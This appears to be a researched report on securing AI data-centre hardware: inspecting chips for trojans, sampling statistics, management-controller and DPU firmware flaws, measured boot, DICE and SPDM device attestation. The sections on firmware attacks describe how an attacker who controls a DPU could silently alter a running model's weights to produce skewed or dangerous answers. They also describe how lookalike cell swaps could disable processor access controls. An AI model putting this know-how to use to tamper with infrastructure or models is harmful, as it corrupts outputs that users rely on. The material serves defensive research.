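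Electronics can also detect when a case is opened. In the NIST lab, removing the cover of an HP laptop disabled it until an administrator unlocked it. The draft SL5 Standard calls for stronger protection for accelerators that handle weights. This protection should cover every part of the chip where confidential data is unencrypted, and might erase secrets when it detects an attack. The standard also asks chip makers to use anti-tamper measures from the design stage onwards, because someone who can modify a chip during manufacturing can bypass every other protection.

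A new server should go into quarantine when it arrives. Both the NSA and Diamond et al. recommend testing new machines on an isolated network, so that a compromised one can't reach anything valuable. A short quarantine won't reveal an implant that stays silent for months, as one of the NSA's beacons did.

The acceptance test is mostly automatic. Diamond and colleagues started servers from a temporary operating system on the network, to avoid relying on the software that came on the drive. The NSA's test checks that the TPM is active, that the parts match the platform certificate, and that Secure Boot is on, so that only signed software can start the machine. The agency wants buyers to test every device eventually, but accepts testing a random subset until the process is fully automatic.

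The buyer then compares the firmware with known good versions. In the NIST project, a commercial scanner looked for unexpected or outdated firmware, and the Seagate drives sent signed hashes of their firmware. The buyer needs the correct hashes for comparison, which the project team got directly from the drive manufacturer. In 2023 the NSA still listed signed reference hashes for a computer's startup firmware as a promising future technology. Even with the correct hashes, the check may not catch tampering if the firmware measures itself, because malicious firmware can report the hash of the genuine version. Servers with a root of trust can avoid this problem and repeat the check at every start-up.

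The SL5 Standard (Thiergart et al.) requires the developer to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery, but it doesn't give a sample size. The tests should confirm that the host can't read protected memory, that the chip produces valid cryptographic proof of its identity and state, and that it rejects unsigned firmware. These tests would expose a security feature that doesn't work, but a chip could pass all of them and still contain a trojan that waits for a trigger.

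### Opening the case

Physical inspection can find tampering that electronic checks miss. The SL5 Standard requires physical inspection of critical components before first use and periodically afterwards, and suggests X-rays, material analysis and electrical testing. The speeds and costs below are rough, since they depend heavily on the equipment and how much detail the inspector wants.

| Method | What it can reveal | What it misses | Speed and cost |
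|---|---|---|---|
| Weighing | Extra boards, batteries or modems | Anything lighter than the normal variation between units | Seconds, very cheap |
| Optical imaging | Extra, missing or relabelled components on a board | Anything under a component, inside a package or between board layers | Minutes per board, cheap |
| X-ray | Extra chips and wires under components or inside packages | Changes to a chip's circuits, and detail behind dense metal | Minutes per board, moderate |
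| CT (a 3D X-ray) | The same, separated by depth | Changes to a chip's circuits | Often hours for a fine scan, expensive |
| Electrical testing | Wrong connections, faulty or substitute parts | Circuits that stay dormant during the test | Seconds to minutes per part, after costly preparation |
| Side-channel comparison | Unusual power use, timing or radio emissions | Trojans that are tiny compared with the chip | Minutes to hours per unit, after costly preparation |
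| Destructive chip imaging | Added or replaced circuits | Changes that look the same in the image | Days for a very small chip, very expensive |

Weighing hardware to detect implants works better on parts than on whole machines. A server with eight accelerators weighs more than 100 kilograms, and an implant the size of a grain of rice weighs a fraction of a gram, so ordinary differences in solder and thermal paste could easily hide it. The implant would be a larger share of the weight of a single network card, although an attacker can remove material from the card to compensate.

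A camera is more promising for inspecting boards, because software can compare thousands of photographs with a reference image and flag any that differ. Photographs would probably have shown the implant in the Ledger cryptocurrency wallet once someone opened the case. They would not show a chip hidden inside another chip's package, but X-rays might, because the extra silicon needs wires and connections that are visible in the image.

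Nobody can yet check every transistor of a packaged chip this way in an ordinary lab. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues note in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) that non-destructive methods either need a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces very intense X-rays, or lack the resolution. Huang, the engineer who estimated what implants cost, developed a way to see the silicon inside packaged chips, but according to *Researchers Spot Silicon-Level Hardware Trojans in Chips*, it can't resolve individual logic cells, the small standard blocks that make up a chip's circuits.

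### Finding a trusted reference

Nearly all of these methods compare a unit with a reference, so their results depend on that reference being free of tampering. Engineers call a trusted sample a golden chip. If an attacker altered one server in transit, any untouched server from the same batch can serve as the reference. But if the attacker altered the masks at the chip factory, every chip in the batch contains the same trojan, and comparing them with each other won't reveal it.

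Inspectors can record the power use of a few chips during a set of tests, then take those chips apart, image their circuits, and compare them with the design. If they match, the recordings become a reference for checking the intact chips. This method assumes that the design itself contains no trojans and that imaging would reveal any in the chips.

Side-channel comparison can typically detect trojans no more than three to four orders of magnitude smaller than the original design, according to *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015). In an accelerator with 200 billion transistors, even a difference of four orders of magnitude would let a trojan of 20 million transistors go unnoticed. Instruments have probably improved since 2015, but a useful trojan can be millions of times smaller than that. The paper also notes that a factory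 able to add a trojan can disable extra circuits built into the chip to detect changes.

### Comparing chips with their designs

*Red Team vs. Blue Team*, a 2023 study by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, is the best public test of destructive imaging. It covered four chips, whose smallest features ranged from 90 nanometres in the oldest technology to 28 in the newest. Thorben Moos had designed the chips during his PhD, so the group had both the chips and their design files.

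Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that the researchers couldn't alter finished chips, so Moos changed the design files instead, and the genuine chips no longer matched them. To the blue team, which didn't know what the changes were or where he had made them, this looked the same as a factory departing from the design. Each of the four chips had ten discrepancies, for a total of 40 among 3.4 million cells. On each chip, four were logic cells where the file showed only filler, and six were cells that differed from those in the file.

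The blue team milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip to expose its lowest layer, then photographed that layer with an electron microscope. Software joined several thousand images and lined them up with the design. To find added cells, it searched the filler areas for vias, the tiny vertical connections that show up as bright dots. To find replaced cells, it compared each cell with a reference image of the same type.

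| Chip | Cells | Area | Imaging time | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.1 mm² | 34 hours | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.8 mm² | 23 hours | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.1 mm² | 53 hours | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 1.0 mm² | 36 hours | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 |

The method found 37 of the 40 replaced cells overall, but it missed half of those on the 28-nanometre chip, which is the result that matters most for modern chips. The 517 false alarms are less of a worry because they amount to about one in every 6,600 cells, and a person can recheck each one. Dust and debris affected 161 cells, and on the smallest chip a single speck could hide a whole row.

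The main chips in AI accelerators are far larger than the chips in the study and can cover about 800 square millimetres. At the speed of the 28-nanometre test, one microscope would need more than three years to photograph one. If false alarms were as dense as in that test, about 300,000 images would need checking. Faster microscopes built for this work exist, and a rich buyer could use many of them. But accelerators also have much smaller features than the chips in the study, so inspecting them would require sharper images.

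Puschner and colleagues hoped that better microscopes and software would find the cells they had missed. Dorschel and colleagues used the same images to see whether that was likely. They combined up to 50 pictures of each type of cell to remove noise, located its vias, and compared all pairs of cells with the same width but different functions. The similarity score was the share of vias that lined up, so a score of 1 meant the two patterns were identical.

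The new software method found all the changes in the original challenge and reduced false alarms on three of the four chips. But the 28-nanometre library contained five pairs with a score of 1, while the 90- and 40-nanometre libraries had one each and the 65-nanometre library had none. Most of the closest pairs did opposite jobs. An inverter, which turns a 1 into a 0, could look the same as a buffer, which passes the 1 on unchanged.

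A few such swaps can disable a processor's access controls. Dorschel and colleagues swapped two cells in a 28-nanometre version of Ibex, a small open-source processor, and three in a 65-nanometre version, without moving any wires. The processor then treated every program as if it had the highest privileges, so any program could read secret keys. They tested this on complete chip designs without manufacturing them, and used the earlier study's pictures to judge what an inspector would see. A trojan this crude would also become apparent as soon as an ordinary program tried something forbidden and succeeded. A stealthier one would need a trigger and many more changed cells.

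This is a serious problem for inspectors, but it doesn't prove that the swaps are undetectable. Dorschel and colleagues stress that the cells are indistinguishable in these particular images. Some electron microscope techniques can show differences in how the factory treated the silicon, though using them across a whole chip would be expensive. The study didn't examine whether electrical tests would catch the swaps. It also suggests that chip designers can cheaply defend against them by finding the lookalike pairs in advance and not using them.

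Design precautions do not replace inspection, however. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest at 7 nanometres, much closer to today's accelerators. Four teams with 23 designers in total tried to harden chip layouts against a red team of three. The paper reports that even the highly optimised layouts kept some exploitable weaknesses.

An AI developer that buys its accelerators normally has no access to the design files, so it can't repeat the Bochum comparison. Nvidia could do it for its own chips, and Google is better placed than most buyers because it designs its own TPUs.

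### How many servers to inspect

Automatic tests can cover every server, but detailed physical inspection usually can't. Suppose a developer buys $N$ units, of which an attacker has altered $K$, and inspects $n$ of them at random. If the inspection never misses, the chance of finding at least one altered unit is very nearly

$$P = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)^K$$

If 10 of 100,000 units have been altered, a random sample of 1,000 has a $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or about 9.6 percent, chance of including at least one of them. To raise that chance to 95 percent, the developer would have to inspect about 26,000 units. If the inspection destroys them and each one costs, say, $30,000, the developer would lose about $780 million of hardware.

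Real inspections do miss things. If each inspection has a probability $d$ of recognising an altered unit, the formula becomes

$$P = 1 - \left(1 - d\,\frac{n}{N}\right)^K$$

| Chance of recognising an altered unit | Chance of finding one among 1,000 inspected | Units to inspect for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9.6% | About 26,000 |
| 50% | 4.9% | About 52,000 |
| 30% | 3.0% | About 86,000 |
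| 20% | 2.0% | Not possible (inspecting all 100,000 gives 89%) |

Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume each inspection has an independent chance of success. All ten altered units probably contain the same implant, so if an X-ray machine can't show it in one server, it won't show it in the other nine, and a bigger sample won't help. False alarms also take time to investigate. In a sample of 1,000, a test that wrongly flags 1 percent of good units would produce about ten false alarms and, on average, 0.1 real finds.

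The chance of detecting tampering depends as much on the number of altered units as on the size of the sample. An attacker who needs to alter only one unit has a 99 percent chance of escaping a random check of 1 percent of them. A trojan in the masks would be in every chip made from them, so taking apart a single chip would reveal it if the imaging were good enough. Destructive imaging of a few chips therefore makes sense against a compromised factory, while tampering in transit, which may affect only a few machines, calls for cheaper checks on every machine.

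Targeted sampling can do much better than random sampling when the developer has some idea where to look. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 units spent a few unexplained days in a warehouse. If the ten altered units are among them, a perfect inspection of 1,000 from that group has a 99.9 percent chance of finding at least one. Even if there is only a 50 percent chance that the altered units are in that group, the overall chance of finding one is about five times higher than with a random sample of the same size. An attacker who knows the rule will avoid suspicious delays, so it makes sense to keep some of the sample random. It also makes sense to inspect more of the machines that the whole checkpoint passes through.

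### What operators have made public

The largest data centre operators have described some of their checks in general terms. Microsoft's Project Odyssey programme tracks the security chips in the company's servers from the factory to the data centre. Suppliers upload a signed list of the chips' identities to a database, and a tamper-evident ledger shows if anyone, including Microsoft's own administrators, later changes the entries. Microsoft can check the identities as workers assemble the chips into boards and racks. When the racks arrive, they go through further checks for tampering in transit, and each server has to prove its identity again before it joins the production network.

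This should catch a swapped motherboard. Finding an added implant would depend on the further checks at the data centre, and Microsoft doesn't say what those are or how many servers go through them.

Google says it removes or disables exposed ports on its machines, monitors storage drives for signs of tampering, and uses cryptographic identity checks, where the hardware supports them, to keep unauthorised devices out. In some cases it also locks racks inside secure enclosures. These measures mainly protect servers already in the building.

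No large operator or frontier AI developer appears to have published how many servers it opens or X-rays, what share of altered units its inspections would catch, or how often it has found tampering. Operators have good reasons to keep some of this secret, since an attacker could use the sampling rate to work out the odds of being caught. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from putting real numbers into the formulas above.

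At a NIST event in January 2026, Jeff Andersen of Google and Eric Eilertson of Microsoft said that cloud providers must verify that their hardware is authentic and need help to do it, according to the summary of *Chip Traceability Viewpoint* (Andersen, Eilertson and colleagues, 2026). Chip factories could provide some of that help. At the same event, Effendi Leobandung of IBM described a way to detect tampering without destroying any chips, using data that a factory collects while making them.

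## Keeping firmware and management controllers intact

A server's firmware can change after the server passes inspection. Manufacturers release new firmware for its parts several times a year, and an attacker can try to install their own version by the same route. In the draft SL5 Standard, Thiergart and colleagues single out firmware because it implements all the other security mechanisms. An attacker who can modify an accelerator's firmware can disable its memory isolation, encryption and ability to prove its state to other machines.

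Malicious firmware can survive reinstalling the operating system because it is stored in memory chips on the circuit boards, separate from the drive. In 2019 Eclypsium, a US company that sells firmware security products, rented a server from IBM's cloud, changed one bit of its management controller's firmware, added a user account and returned the server. When Eclypsium rented the same server again, IBM's cleaning process had removed the account but not the altered firmware. IBM then began rewriting this firmware between customers.

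An AI server has a lot of firmware to protect. According to Eclypsium, one server contains thousands of separate programs. The counts below are typical of a server with eight accelerators.

| Part | Number | What its firmware controls |
|---|---|---|
| Management controller | 1 or 2 | Power, remote access, updates to other parts |
| Host startup firmware | 1 | Memory settings, which operating system starts |
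| Host processors | 2 | Memory encryption, the first startup checks |
| Accelerators | 8 | Memory isolation, proof of identity |
| Scale-up switch chips | 2 to 4 | Traffic between accelerators |
| Network cards | 8 to 10 | Cluster traffic, direct access to host memory |
| Drives | 8 to 10 | Reading, writing and encrypting stored data |
| Power supplies | 6 | Voltage and emergency shutdown |

Each server has about 40 parts with their own firmware, so a cluster of 100,000 accelerators has about half a million. These parts come from many manufacturers, each with its own update schedule and signing keys.

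### From power-on to a running server

The order varies between manufacturers. A server with a separate root-of-trust chip on its main board typically starts like this:

1. The root-of-trust chip starts as soon as the server has electricity, using code fixed in its silicon. It keeps the management controller and the host switched off for now.
2. The chip reads the management controller's firmware, checks the signature and lets the controller start.
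3. It checks the host's startup firmware in the same way. When an operator turns the server on, the host's processor checks the firmware again, using the hash of a key that the server's manufacturer permanently stored in it.
4. The startup firmware sets up memory and looks for devices. Accelerators, network cards and drives start their own firmware, each with its own checks.
5. The startup firmware checks the signature on the boot loader, a small program that then checks and loads the core of the operating system.
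6. The operating system loads its drivers, which may send more firmware to the accelerators. The accelerators check that firmware before running it.

Engineers use "secure boot" to mean a startup process in which each stage runs only code with a valid signature. The capitalized term "Secure Boot" usually means only the fifth step, so a server can have Secure Boot turned on while nothing checks the firmware that enforces it.

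Measured boot keeps a record and lets everything run. Each piece of code hashes the next piece before starting it and sends the hash to a protected register, often in the server's Trusted Platform Module. Software can't write a value of its choice to this register. It can only mix in another hash:

$$r_i = H(r_{i-1} \,\|\, m_i)$$

Here $r_i$ is the value of the register after piece $i$, $m_i$ is the hash of that piece, $\|$ means joining two strings of bits, and $H$ is a hash function. The register starts from a fixed value, so the same code in the same order always gives the same result. If the third piece is malicious, its hash $m_3$ is already in the register before it runs, and it would have to break the hash function to return the register to the expected value.

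A separate log lists the individual hashes, so a checker can see which piece changed. The record provides protection only if another machine checks it and withholds something valuable, such as the decryption key for the model weights, when the values are wrong.

The two methods catch different things:

| What runs on the server | Secure boot | Measured boot |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware without a valid signature | Refuses it | Records an unknown hash |
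| An old signed version with a known flaw | Accepts it, unless it has rollback protection | Records the old version's hash |
| Malicious firmware signed with a stolen key | Accepts it | Records an unknown hash |
| Approved firmware that an attacker takes over later | Accepts it | Records the approved hash |

Management controllers often run for months between restarts, so an attacker who takes one over through a software flaw can keep control of it for a long time while every startup hash still matches its expected value.

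### Old versions and damaged firmware

Manufacturers' signatures on old firmware generally stay valid after somebody finds a flaw in it. BlackLotus, malware that criminals could buy for about $5,000 in late 2022, exploited the same problem on Windows computers. Microsoft had fixed the flaw in its boot program in January 2022, but computers still accepted the older signed version, so BlackLotus included a copy.

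Rollback protection stops attackers from reinstalling old firmware with known flaws. Each release has a security version number, and the device stores the lowest number it will accept, often by burning fuses in the chip, which can't be undone. Once that minimum is raised, an operator can't return to the previous version if the new one crashes. Careful operators therefore install an update, watch it for a while and only then raise the minimum, which leaves the old version installable in the meantime.

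Firmware recovery is mainly useful against sabotage. NIST's 2018 guidelines on firmware resilience recommend that devices be able to detect damaged firmware and restore a good copy from protected storage. Without this, an attacker who erases the firmware of 12,500 servers can stop a training run for days. If each repair takes half an hour, 50 technicians would need 125 hours each, even if no board needs replacing. The protected copy also needs updates, or an attacker could damage the current firmware to make the server restore an old, flawed version.

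### Caliptra and OpenTitan

Buyers usually can't examine a root of trust, because manufacturers keep the designs secret. Two projects publish theirs.

AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced Caliptra in 2022. It is a small block of circuits that a chip maker builds into a larger chip, such as a processor or an accelerator. Code fixed in the block checks and hashes Caliptra's own firmware, and the block then stores measurements for the rest of the chip. Later versions can also check the surrounding chip's firmware against a signed list. Caliptra supports rollback protection. The chip's manufacturer has to sign Caliptra's firmware and, more unusually, the chip's owner can require its own signature as well. If the owner does, someone who steals the manufacturer's key can't install malicious firmware without the owner's key.

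OpenTitan is a design for a complete security chip with its own processor, which can serve as the separate chip in the first three steps above. Google launched the project in 2019, and the non-profit lowRISC manages it. Google announced in February 2025 that production had begun.

Anyone can search these designs for mistakes, which is an advantage over a secret design, but a buyer can't tell from a published design whether the factory followed it. OpenTitan uses the Ibex processor, in which Dorschel and colleagues disabled the access controls by swapping two or three cells.

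### A computer that never switches off

Administrators can use a server's management controller to restart the server, reinstall its software, watch its screen, and update its firmware. The controller is an attractive target because an intruder who controls it can do the same, and security software on the host can detect very little of this activity.

Nvidia's security testers found that a management controller could write directly to the memory chip holding the host's startup firmware and settings. They used this access to turn off Secure Boot and confirmed the attack on real equipment.

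The best-known flaw is in MegaRAC, management firmware that the US company AMI sells to many server makers. Eclypsium disclosed the flaw, CVE-2024-54085, in March 2025, and it received the maximum severity score of 10. An attacker could skip the login, become an administrator of the controller, and then install malware, alter firmware, or damage the server's firmware so badly that the server would no longer start.

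Equipment confirmed to be affected included servers from Asus, boards from ASRock Rack and the HPE Cray XD670, which holds eight Nvidia accelerators and is sold for training large models. Eclypsium also found more than 1,000 potentially vulnerable controllers exposed to the internet. AMI released a fix a week before the disclosure, but server makers then had to build it into their own firmware, and operators had to install the updated firmware.

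In June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of those attackers are known to have exploited, and gave federal agencies three weeks to fix it. It was the first management controller flaw on the list. CISA did not identify the attackers or victims, so there is no public link to an AI cluster.

In the next stage of an attack, an intruder who already has administrator rights could use flaws in Supermicro's controllers to try to stay in the system. The controllers check the signature on an update before installing it. Nvidia's researchers found a way around this check, which Supermicro fixed in January 2025. In September the security company Binarly reported a way around the fix (CVE-2025-7937) and a second flaw that could also defeat the controller's root of trust (CVE-2025-6198). The controller used information inside the uploaded file to decide which parts to check,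 so an attacker could make the controller check genuine code instead of the modified parts. Supermicro released new firmware for the affected boards and said it knew of no attacks using the flaws. These flaws are unrelated to the chips that Bloomberg alleged in 2018 and are far better documented.

Researchers found both the AMI flaw and the first of the flaws Binarly reported while examining fixes for earlier vulnerabilities, so operators can't assume a patched controller is safe.

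In September 2026, *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) disclosed critical flaws in how OpenBMC handles IPMI, an old protocol for managing servers remotely. Some let an attacker bypass the login, and others let a user gain extra privileges. OpenBMC is an open-source alternative to products like MegaRAC, but publishing its code did not prevent these flaws.

In a conference talk the same year, *bootkit in front of a bootkit*, Eclypsium researcher Lyakhov demonstrated an attack on Nvidia's BlueField-3. This is a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor and operating system. Operators buy DPUs partly for security, because a DPU can handle encryption and filtering out of the host's reach. Lyakhov bypassed the card's secure boot, installed malicious startup code on it, and then accessed the host's memory from the card.

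There are few publicly known cases of malware in management controllers. In 2021 the Iranian security company Amnpardaz described an implant in HPE controllers that repeatedly wiped the servers' drives. When an administrator tried to update the firmware, the implant blocked the update and displayed false success messages. The wiping exposed the implant, but an attacker who wanted to steal data would have no reason to wipe the drives.

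### Changing a model while it runs

On 29 October 2026 Eclypsium published an experiment that used this kind of access on a language model. The company worked with Nvidia and used an Nvidia computing platform. Eclypsium sells products that detect firmware tampering, so it benefits from alarm about such tampering, but Nvidia had no obvious reason to exaggerate a weakness in its own platform.

In the experiment, the attacker needs control of the DPU or the management controller, and certain protections have to be off, according to *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* (Kalaycı, 2026), a Turkish account of CNN's reporting. An attacker who controls the DPU can then read and change the code and data in the server's memory.

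The researchers used their access to alter a model's weights remotely. In one demonstration, the altered model gave a much higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In the other, it advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate care (何, 2026, *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*). An attack could take less than a minute, and users would not notice it.

Checking the model's file doesn't help here, because the file never changes. *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (International Business Times, 2026) quotes the study's term for this, an "integrity gap" between the verified file and the running model. Eclypsium's announcement, *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026), describes the attack as invisible to traditional security controls. It is harder to detect than the swapped model at Prime Intellect, which a hash of the loaded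 weights could have exposed.

Nvidia replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block this route. Two independent hardware security experts who reviewed the findings for CNN considered them credible. Both positions can be right. A server's IOMMU, which limits the parts of memory each device can access, can stop a hostile network card from reaching the weights, but some operators turn it off or loosen it on AI servers because it can slow direct transfers between accelerators and network cards. Eclypsium also stresses that the value of such controls depends on how operators configure them.

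An attacker may not need to go through firmware, since *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) reports that the host is the easiest target. Malicious firmware is mainly useful because it is harder to detect and can survive a clean-up. The article also quotes an example of a subtler goal than a wrong medical answer, in which a small change could make a coding model more likely to choose an unsafe software component. If a developer uses that model to write its own code, the attacker could gain new ways into the cluster.

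Two chosen answers are enough to show that the attack is possible, but it would affect a training run differently from a finished model. In a common training recipe, the accelerators keep a more precise master copy of the weights and rewrite the working copy from it at every step. A change to the working copy would therefore last for one step, apart from a small effect on the gradients, while a change to the master copy would carry on into later steps and the next checkpoint. If several groups of accelerators each hold a full copy, the operator can compare hashes between the groups to find a copy that differs. This doesn't work if the groups share a single copy split into slices, because no slice has a duplicate.

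For a finished model, the operator could hash the weights in the accelerators' memory every few minutes. A fast accelerator can read 192 gigabytes in well under a second, although computing the hash takes longer. But the hashing program runs on the server it is checking, so an attacker who controls that server's memory might alter the program too.

### Closing the routes in

The first defence is to put management controllers on a separate network that only a few administrators' machines can reach. This would have protected the controllers that Eclypsium found on the public internet. It does less against an attacker who is already inside a server, because many servers also connect the host to the controller internally, and attackers could exploit the AMI flaw through that connection too. An intruder could then move from the host to its controller and from there to the management network. To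 prevent this, operators can disable the internal connection where they don't need it and block controllers from contacting each other.

A second defence is to collect firmware hashes from every machine and compare them with a list of approved versions. The buyer does this once when the servers arrive, and a fleet-wide system repeats it for as long as they are in use. In a fleet of 12,500 identical servers, the firmware should also be identical, so one that differs stands out even if the manufacturer never published the correct hash. But if one part in 1,000 is only waiting for an update, half a million parts will produce 500 mismatches that staff must investigate. Firmware that measures itself can also hide tampering, much as the HPE implant faked updates, so a separate root-of-trust chip that reads the controller's memory directly gives better evidence.

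Signed updates don't protect firmware if the signing key leaks. In 2023 criminals published files stolen from the computer maker MSI. Binarly found that the files included firmware signing keys for 57 products and, for 116 products, keys that the processor uses in the third startup step above. The hash stored in the processor is permanent, so owners of those machines can't simply replace a leaked key. A year later Binarly found that more than 800 products from several manufacturers relied on a test key from AMI whose name included "DO NOT TRUST". The key's private half had leaked on a public website.

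The SL5 Standard depends heavily on manufacturers' keys. Its control SI-7(10) requires accelerators to accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, even when an attacker fully controls the host. SI-7(9) requires accelerators to check their startup process using a hardware root of trust and to store the measurements, so that another machine can confirm which firmware started. The two controls together are stronger than a signature check alone, because firmware signed with a stolen key would still produce a hash that isn't on the developer's list of approved hashes.

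However, the firmware protections in SI-7(10) cover only accelerators in weight enclaves, the isolated parts of the network that hold the weights. The draft leaves startup checks on management controllers, network cards and other parts to the developer's own policies and to existing frameworks, one of which requires checks on every component that supports them. Eclypsium's experiment started from a DPU or a management controller, so even perfect accelerator firmware would not by itself have kept the attacker out. Against that kind of attack, the draft relies on a different control, under which the accelerator blocks the host and other devices from its protected memory.

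Neither signatures nor hashes help if an attacker gets into the manufacturer's own build system. In December 2020 the security company FireEye discovered that intruders had added malicious code to a product of the software company SolarWinds before SolarWinds signed it. As many as 18,000 customers had installed the compromised version. If that happened to a firmware maker, the malicious version would have a valid signature and its hash would be on the official list. A developer can reduce the damage by installing each update first on servers that hold no model weights and watching their network traffic, though malicious code can be written to stay inactive during such a test. A developer with access to the source code could also build the firmware itself and compare the result with the manufacturer's version. This is possible for open projects such as OpenBMC and Caliptra, but most firmware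 in an AI server is closed-source.

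## Verifying the identity of each device

A hash of a network card's firmware is useful only if the operator knows which card it came from. Many systems still identify a device by its serial number or network address, both of which a counterfeit can copy. NIST SP 800-53, the US catalogue that the SL5 Standard builds on, mentions network addresses as one way to identify devices.

A private key gives better evidence, because a device can show that it holds the key without revealing it. The verifier sends the device a random number, the device signs it with its private key, and the verifier checks the signature with the matching public key. If the device also signs the hashes of its firmware, the result is an attestation.

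Two controls in the draft SL5 Standard depend on verifying device identity. IA-3 requires accelerators in weight enclaves to authenticate each other before exchanging data, and to prove their identity and firmware to remote machines, without trusting the host. SC-28(3) requires each accelerator to keep its keys in a dedicated store that the host can't read. Thiergart and colleagues apply both controls only to accelerators, not to network cards or management controllers. The NIST catalogue permits such limits because authenticating every device in a large organisation is hard.

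### Making the key in the factory

Each device needs its own secret and a certificate, which is a signed statement linking the matching public key to that device. Google's *Open Profile for DICE*, a design guide for device identity, describes three ways to provide them.

In the first method, a controlled facility generates a random secret of at least 256 bits and a certificate, and the factory writes both to the chip. The facility is supposed to destroy its copy of the secret. A buyer can't check that it did, and an employee who kept a copy could impersonate the chip for as long as it is in use.

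In the second approach, the chip creates its secret by combining its own randomness with randomness injected in the factory, so the complete secret never leaves the chip. The chip outputs only the public key, and a certificate authority in the factory signs a certificate for it. This removes the list of secrets that someone could steal, but a thief who got the authority's signing key could certify any number of fake devices.

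In the third method, the manufacturer stores a hash of each public key, and an online service issues certificates later, on request. A cluster with no internet connection, as the SL5 Standard calls for, would have to collect the certificates in advance.

Google's guide also includes a factory test to catch unprogrammed chips. These chips use a secret made entirely of zeros, so the factory checks that an all-zero secret does not reproduce the identity of the chip being tested.

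### An identity that changes with the firmware

A fixed key can prove that a card is genuine, but a genuine card may be running malicious firmware. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) links the two. Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) sets out what happens each time the device resets:

1. The engine, a small piece of trusted code or circuitry, reads the device secret. Nothing else can read it.
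2. The engine hashes the first piece of firmware.
3. It mixes the hash with the device secret to make a new secret.
4. It locks the device secret until the next reset, then starts the firmware and hands over the new secret.

The third step can use this formula:

$$s_1 = \mathrm{HMAC}(s_0,\; H(c_1))$$

Here $s_0$ is the device secret, $c_1$ is the first piece of firmware, $H$ is a hash function, and HMAC is a hash that also takes a secret key. The standard also allows a plain hash, $H(s_0 \,\|\, H(c_1))$, but HMAC protects the device secret better.

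If an attacker replaces the firmware, $H(c_1)$ changes and so does $s_1$. The malicious firmware never receives the old $s_1$ and can't calculate it because the engine has already locked $s_0$.

Google's guide repeats the process for each later layer of software:

$$s_{n+1} = \mathrm{KDF}(s_n,\; H(x_{n+1}))$$

KDF is a key derivation function, which turns one secret into another. The input $x_{n+1}$ covers the next layer's code, its settings, the authority that signed it, and whether the device is in a special state such as debug mode.

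A legitimate update changes $s_1$ too, so the verifier needs another way to recognise the device. In Google's design, the device secret also produces a permanent key pair, and the manufacturer certifies the public key. During startup, the engine uses the permanent private key to sign a certificate for a second key pair, derived from $s_1$, and then erases the permanent private key from memory. The new certificate includes the hash of the firmware, so after an update the verifier can tell that this is the same device with different firmware.

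DICE also helps a device recover from some attacks. If an intruder exploits a flaw in approved firmware and copies that layer's secret, they can impersonate the device from another machine, as the Trusted Computing Group warns. Once the operator installs a fix, the device derives a new secret, which the intruder can't calculate unless they have also stolen the secret of the layer below. But the stolen secret will keep working until verifiers stop accepting the old firmware's hash.

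On complex chips, the manufacturer may be able to update the engine itself, and the standard doesn't include those updates in the measurement. A malicious engine could therefore give out the secret that belongs to genuine firmware, and the verifier would not detect this.

### One exchange, step by step

The verifier and the device also need a common set of messages, usually the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) from the industry body DMTF. Version 1.4 of the *SPDM Specification*, from May 2025, supports signatures and key exchange meant to withstand quantum computers. In February 2026, the specification became part of an international standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026).

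The table follows one exchange in which a server's startup firmware checks a network card.

| Step | What the card sends | What the verifier checks | What fails as a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | The versions and algorithms it supports | That they share a strong enough option | A card that supports only weak algorithms |
| Certificates | A chain of certificates that ends with its own | Every signature, up to a root certificate the operator trusts | A key that the manufacturer never certified |
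| Challenge | A signature that covers a new random number from the verifier | That the signature matches the certificate and the number | A copied certificate without its private key, or a recorded answer |
| Measurements | Signed hashes of its firmware and settings | The signature, and each hash against an approved list | A genuine card with altered or outdated firmware |
| Session keys | A signed, one-time public value | The signature, and that both ends now have the same keys | Reading or changing later messages in the session |

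Certificates are public, so an attacker can copy a whole chain from a genuine card. The verifier exposes the copy by challenging the card to sign a random number. This challenge also defeats a replay attack, in which the attacker records a genuine card's answer and plays it back later, because the recorded signature covers an earlier number. The recording would work if the verifier reused that number.

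The signature covers more than the random number. In a patch for SPDM support posted to the Linux kernel mailing list (LKML) in February 2026, it is computed over a hash of all the messages exchanged so far. If an attacker deleted the strong algorithms from the card's list in transit to force a weaker choice, the two ends would have different records of the messages, and the signature would not match.

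The last step, key exchange, is often optional. OpenPRoT, an open specification for roots of trust, requires devices to support certificates, challenges and measurements but only recommends key exchange. Without session keys, the check proves only that a genuine card answered at that moment. An interposer (a device placed between the card and the server) could relay the challenges and responses unchanged, then alter all later traffic.

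The checks take little time. *Benchmarking the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) for component authentication* (Alves, Albertini and Simplicio, 2023) tested a virtual device and found that setting up SPDM took tens of milliseconds. *A UEFI System with SPDM to Protect Against Unauthorized Device Connections* (de Freitas, Simplicio and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on a whole machine by emulating a computer that authenticates every expansion card and USB device at startup. Across 10,000 starts with SPDM and 10,000 without, SPDM increased the instructions needed for startup by 13 percent and the processor cycles by 8 percent. The extra cycles take about 0.3 seconds at the processor's top speed. Real devices may sign more slowly than emulated ones, but even a much longer delay would matter little on a server that runs for weeks between restarts.

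### Getting onto the network

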